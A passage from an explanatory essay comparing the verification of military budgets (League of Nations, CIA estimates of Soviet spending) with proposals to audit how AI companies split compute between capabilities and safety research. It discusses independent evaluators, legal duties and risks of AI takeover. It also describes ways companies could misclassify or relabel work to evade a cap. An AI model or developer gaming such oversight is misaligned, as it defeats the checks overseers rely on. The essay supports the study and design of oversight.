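| Francs | Down 26.5% | None |
| Dollars | Down 25% | None |

Differences in pay also distort comparisons, because a volunteer army usually has to offer higher wages than a conscript army and so can cost more without being stronger. Even within one country, the price of similar weapons varied. Two British torpedo boats built in a naval dockyard cost about £226 per ton, while two from a private shipbuilder cost about £200.

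In 1982 UN experts recommended conversion rates based on what each currency could buy, along with price indexes for military goods. These would have dealt with part of the problem, but analysts would have needed reliable price data from every country, including the secretive ones.

Spending outside the defence budget is harder to correct for, because an outsider has to find it first. Some governments pay for imported arms from separate funds, often filled by oil or mineral revenue. Armed forces may run businesses and keep the income. A general science budget may include military research without showing how much. Other items are public but easy to miss, such as soldiers' pensions in a social security budget.

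The same government can also report very different totals under different definitions. Britain's defence ministry gave its 2019 budget as £38 billion but reported £46.5 billion of defence spending to NATO, according to Transform Defence's *Reassessing SIPRI’s military expenditure estimate for the United Kingdom* (2021). Reclassifying spending can create a false trend. If a government moves its border troops from the defence ministry to the interior ministry, the defence budget falls even though the number of troops stays the same. SIPRI therefore prioritises a consistent definition for each country over time, and recommends its data more for following trends than for close comparisons between countries.

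Even a consistent spending trend can mislead. The League's committee described a country that finishes building a fortress and then spends part of the saving on guns to put inside, so its spending falls while its armaments grow.

### The dispute over Soviet spending

Western analysts faced all these problems when they tried to estimate the Soviet military budget. From the early 1970s to the late 1980s, Moscow published a single figure each year, between about 17 and 20 billion roubles. The figure hardly changed while Soviet forces received new missiles, ships and aircraft, and few Western analysts believed it.

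The CIA made its own estimates of Soviet military spending by using satellite photographs and other intelligence to count troops and weapons, then working out what the same forces would cost at American prices and wages. Critics pointed out that this method priced poorly paid Soviet conscripts at the wages of American volunteers. When Congress raised American soldiers' pay, the estimate of Soviet spending rose too. Other critics thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet spending, particularly on new weapons.

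The agency also estimated Soviet defence spending in roubles to judge the burden on the Soviet economy. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of defence's share of national output, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had concluded that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it had thought. Some politicians took the revision as evidence of a huge military build-up, but the CIA had not discovered twice as many weapons. If anything, the revision suggested that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than analysts had believed.

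In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the figure the Soviet government had previously published. Many Western analysts still thought the new figure was too low. Because officials set the prices of Soviet weapons, even an honest total might not have shown what the forces really cost the country.

The CIA's estimates were useful for studying the Soviet economy, but they could not have verified a 10 per cent budget cut. Analysts estimated spending from the weapons they had already counted, so they could not use the spending figure to check that count. States with good satellite photographs would have done better to limit missiles directly, as the American and Soviet arms control treaties of the period did.

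### The case for publishing budgets anyway

Supporters of budget reporting have usually not claimed that it could prove compliance. In the 1937 debate, the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour argued that uncertainty made each power spend more for fear of falling behind its neighbours, and that a frank exchange of figures would help. The Swedish delegate, Rickard Sandler, conceded that publishing the figures would not itself reduce armaments but said it was an indispensable basis for reducing them. The New Zealand delegation's account, also at the National Library of New Zealand, reports both speeches.

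Published figures can also expose inconsistencies. Britain's two totals for 2019 differ by £8.5 billion, and anyone can ask what makes up the difference. The League's committee thought that comparing a country's statements from year to year, and questioning its officials about the changes, would reveal valuable information about its armaments. This would not catch a government that kept a whole programme out of its accounts, but it would make small adjustments harder to hide.

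Evidence that reporting becomes a habit is only modest. By 2010, 124 states had filed with the UN at least once, and participation had risen after the UN held regional workshops and simplified the form. Yet few states filed every year, and the numbers later fell. SIPRI's *Transparency in arms procurement* (2020) describes participation in such exchanges as very low and the information as insufficient to assess military developments fully. The funding declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have a similar weakness, since states face no penalty for filing them carelessly.

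### Lessons for other promises checked through accounts

The League of Nations' committee wrote a one-sentence definition of military spending, then decided that it would cause endless disputes on its own. It added a list of what counted and wanted detailed instructions as well. A promise about safety spending also needs such a list and instructions, which OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge lacked.

A reconciliation table would be as useful for a company as for a government. A company can easily produce a special report showing that it kept its promise, but the report means little unless an auditor can trace each figure to the books the company uses to run its business. The rules for converting figures from the books to the report also have to stay the same from year to year, or a company could meet a target by relabeling its spending.

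Limits on new spending do not cover what a state or company already owns. The League's cap would have left existing stockpiles alone, and a company that stopped buying chips could keep training models with the ones it had.

The League's 14-month delay would be much more serious for AI, because a company can train and release a model in less time. As a partial remedy, the committee proposed that governments file a statement based on the approved budget, a quick account of payments soon after the year ended, and later the audited accounts. Supervisors could have acted on warning signs in the early filings and used the audited accounts to settle the matter later.

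Members of the committee disagreed about how much supervisors should be allowed to see. When a government asked for a higher limit because of inflation, or for an exemption for emergency spending, most members were willing to accept its explanation without demanding unpublished documents. The Swiss and British members thought that supervisors might sometimes need those documents. The Soviet case supports their view, since the accounts published before 1989 left out about three-quarters of the spending that the Soviet government later admitted.

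## How could an outsider check where an AI company's compute goes?

AI companies have no equivalent of the League of Nations' standard form for military spending. In November 2026 Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean proposed one for chips on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each AI company would log what its chips do and sort the work into capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and everything else. An independent auditor would check the result, and the company would publish the share of computing that went to each category. Larsen and Dean call this a verified compute allocation disclosure. Its main advantage is that a company that slowed down could prove it to rivals willing to slow down only if others did.

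### From a log entry to a published share

The company would first build a database of every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, it would also record who owns the job, which code and data the job uses, and which AI agents started it or were started by it. For a customer's request, it would also record which model answered, how much text the model processed and whether the exchange will later be used for training. It would keep the transcript too, unless it has promised the customer not to store data.

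An old chip does less computing in an hour than a new one, so the company would convert all its chip-hours into a common unit. Suppose half of a company's chips are new and run four times as fast as the rest. If the company uses the new chips for capabilities research and the old ones for everything else, that research takes 50 per cent of the chip-hours but 80 per cent of the computing power. A researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team said most of the team's compute was on the oldest chips, so a count of chip-hours would have overstated the team's share.

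AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. That includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and any internal use of AI to help with these. Idle chips, such as spares and new racks that nobody has switched on, are a separate category.

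The company might publish the shares every two weeks, along with its method, an error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassified, and the descriptions made this obvious, an outsider reading one sample would find at least one misclassified project 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth were misclassified, the chance would be 45 per cent with one sample and 91 per cent with four samples over two months.

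### A smaller share of a larger total

Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with two hypothetical disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from the same company after it has moved compute to other uses.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed into training | 2% | 1% |
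| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Customers receive about 70 per cent of the compute this frees, which would reduce the commercial loss.

A company can cut the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research and still use more compute for it. If the company starts with 100 units of compute, capabilities research gets 66. If its total then quadruples and the share falls to 20 per cent, capabilities research gets 80 units, which is 21 per cent more than before, even though the share has fallen by more than two-thirds. To hold the amount at 66 units, the company would have to cut the share to 16.5 per cent.

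Totals can grow that fast. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic was among the fastest-growing companies, and spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips. But if compute grew at that rate, capabilities research would return to its original 66 units after about 13 months, even with a 15 per cent cap. Outsiders therefore need to know a company's total compute as well as the share that goes to each use.

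Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean very rapid progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on a more lasting arrangement. They are "not very confident" in any particular detail of the plan.

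For the estimate to hold, the cap would have to cover the companies that set the pace, and the compute they moved elsewhere would have to add little to capabilities. The result also depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it receives, and compute doubles every six months. A lab at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. A lab that cuts its research share from *s*₀ to *s* needs *T* months, where

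2^(*T*/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ √(*s*/*s*₀)

Halving the share raises *T* to 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute were not growing. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent gives a delay of about nine months, close to Larsen and Dean's figure of one year. The similarity is weak confirmation because Gan took the 18-month baseline from the AI Futures Project's own example.

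### How accurate would an audit be?

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to make the figures look good. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure.

If they mean 6 per cent of all the company's compute, that is accurate enough to distinguish the two disclosures in the table, since 66 and 20 are far apart. It is less suitable for checking a cap, because a company that reported 15 per cent might really be at 21. It would be too crude to check a promise about safety research, which gets less than 6 per cent of the compute in the full-speed example.

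*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two separate jobs for an auditor, who must confirm that the chips in view are doing what the company says and that the company has no other chips. The second job resembles the inspectors' search for undeclared chemical weapons in Syria, which took far longer than checking the declared ones. AI companies may be easier to check because they rent much of their compute from a few large suppliers. An auditor could compare a company's log with those suppliers' bills.

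Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI down needs both checks, even if the plan isn't explicitly about compute. For example, a rule that companies must get approval before a large training run depends on assurance that nobody is training a model on chips the auditor can't see. Lifland also warns against delaying only the large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and capabilities could jump when training resumed.

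The companies' own records fall far short of this. Gan quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that managers assess as a whole rather than job by job. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, which happens to match the share in Larsen and Dean's full-speed example. The estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week, which is too short to establish a typical share, and nobody outside the company could tell whether staff had been generous in labelling jobs as safety work.

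Without such records, outsiders have only estimates that don't separate safety work from other work. In the estimates Gan collects for 2025, research and development accounts for about half of OpenAI's compute spending and about 60 per cent of Anthropic's.

### Telling capabilities research from safety research

Auditors can count chip-hours with some confidence, and cloud providers can usually tell whether a job is training a model or running one. The purpose of a research job is much harder to establish. For example, training a model to find mistakes in code written by another model could help people supervise AI, and it could also improve the company's coding product.

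Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition: restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so if companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but a cap would then also limit safety research and customers' access to models. Westover and Sheffield value that access because it spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

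They therefore exclude some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, and accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also see little point in arguing over activities that use very little compute.

Over-counting is sensible for a cap, but it can discourage safety research. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, the team that trains the code-checking model would use up part of the company's capabilities allowance. A company near its limit would have a reason to drop that work, even if it were the most useful safety research available.

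Gan's model suggests that the overlap between safety and capabilities research matters a great deal. Gan tested fixed rules for dividing compute under 13 assumptions about how safety research works, and compared each rule with the one a fully informed regulator would choose. In the ten cases where safety work did not advance capabilities, the regulator's ignorance added at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Where safety work did advance capabilities, that ignorance added as much as 5.9 points in the main scenario. The risk levels are assumptions, but the comparison gives auditors a good reason to record which safety projects also advance capabilities.

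The heading "other research" can include product development, so it also doesn't measure safety work. The disclosure would need a separate line for a promise like OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

### Measuring the models instead

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) accepts that limits on compute are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are "fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards a company must meet before going further, and with limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

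Limiting progress requires a way to measure it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and suggested that companies use it to set common limits. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

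Loss has one clear advantage over compute shares because it falls when researchers find better methods, even if they use no more chips. But it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants, so a company could greatly improve a model in that stage while its loss stayed the same. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The companies produce both curves themselves, so an auditor would need to check them as much as compute figures.

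### Evaluators inside the companies

The strongest outside check now operating is METR's work inside Anthropic, which began in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's six staff there can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto their published analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

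OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's first review that autumn, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), predates the new access and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models pursuing unintended goals was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

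Two publications on 5 November drew on much fuller access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed that finding, so its publication is good evidence that METR can publicly disagree with a company that gives it access.

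According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where the cuts mattered, but it adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

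These evaluators assess danger and the speed of research, so a compute audit would be a different task. They may be well placed to do it, because Anthropic gives compute information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish but may show to evaluators. If Anthropic agreed to publish a share of its compute use, METR could in principle confirm the figure without revealing the log behind it.

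Leicht doubts that periodic reports or embedded evaluators can keep up if AI systems begin to build their successors quickly. A fortnightly compute figure would arrive sooner than a quarterly risk report but contain much less information.

### Industry standards and legal duties

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could settle the definitions a compute audit needs, including conversion rates between chips. It would also let the companies write the rules by which outsiders judge them. Karpf had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself, given companies' strong commercial incentives to race.

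The 2023 White House commitments are a poor precedent for relying on companies' goodwill because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody created a mechanism to monitor them. The September 2026 accord improves on this by requiring outside auditors, but those auditors check a company's controls on its models, not where its compute goes.

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. It does not require them to disclose how they divide their compute. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies include this disclosure in their frameworks anyway, since the law penalises false statements about the frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than half an hour of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. Larsen and Dean accept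 that the disclosure should move as soon as possible to a channel where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computing power they used to train each one and to give regulators the figure on request. That could help an auditor check one large entry in a company's compute log, but the figure doesn't cover the rest of the company's computing, and the public doesn't see it.

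| Check | What outsiders can examine | Does it reach spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Audited compute disclosure (proposed) | Chip-hours by purpose | Yes |
| Financial filings | Total compute costs and the cost of serving customers | Yes, but not the purpose of research |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and internal evidence | Possibly, but not in public so far |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | Only if the agreement includes it |
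| White House accord | Controls on models | No |
| Planned standards body | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | No, unless a company adds it |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, on a regulator's request | Training compute for each model |

### Secrecy, cost and those left out

Companies can reasonably object that a detailed compute log would reveal their research plans. The published shares would reveal far less. Anthropic's prospectus already lets investors estimate how much compute serves paying customers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have now chosen to publish loss curves, which companies rarely share. Lifland regards publication as desirable but not essential, because an auditor could see the log and report only whether the company had kept its promise.

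The work and compute this checking would take are harder to judge before anyone has tried it. The League's committee needed about 130 meetings to examine 19 countries, and an AI company's log would contain far more entries than a national budget. AI classifiers would do most of the sorting, but they would use compute too, as OpenAI's monitoring of its models already does. Closely reading only a sample of jobs would take much less of both. Larsen and Dean also expect some benefit inside the company, because a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would want staff to check it first.

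A cap would burden some companies more than others. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and that cynics may think Meta has less to lose by doing so. Companies outside the scheme could also catch up, though perhaps slowly if they are small. For example, a leading company with 1,000 units of compute and a 15 per cent cap could still devote 150 units to capabilities research, while an uncapped rival using 66 per cent of its 200 units would devote 132.

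The same reasoning appears in the debate about China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Both arguments depend on China remaining short of chips. Parrack considers the possibilities that export controls fail and that China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

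An agreement between the two countries would need stronger checks than a company audit, because neither government would trust an auditor the other had chosen. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools for this aren't ready. Until they are, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. That would be easier to verify than a 15 per cent cap, but it would also cut off customers and safety researchers, who would keep most of the compute under the cap.
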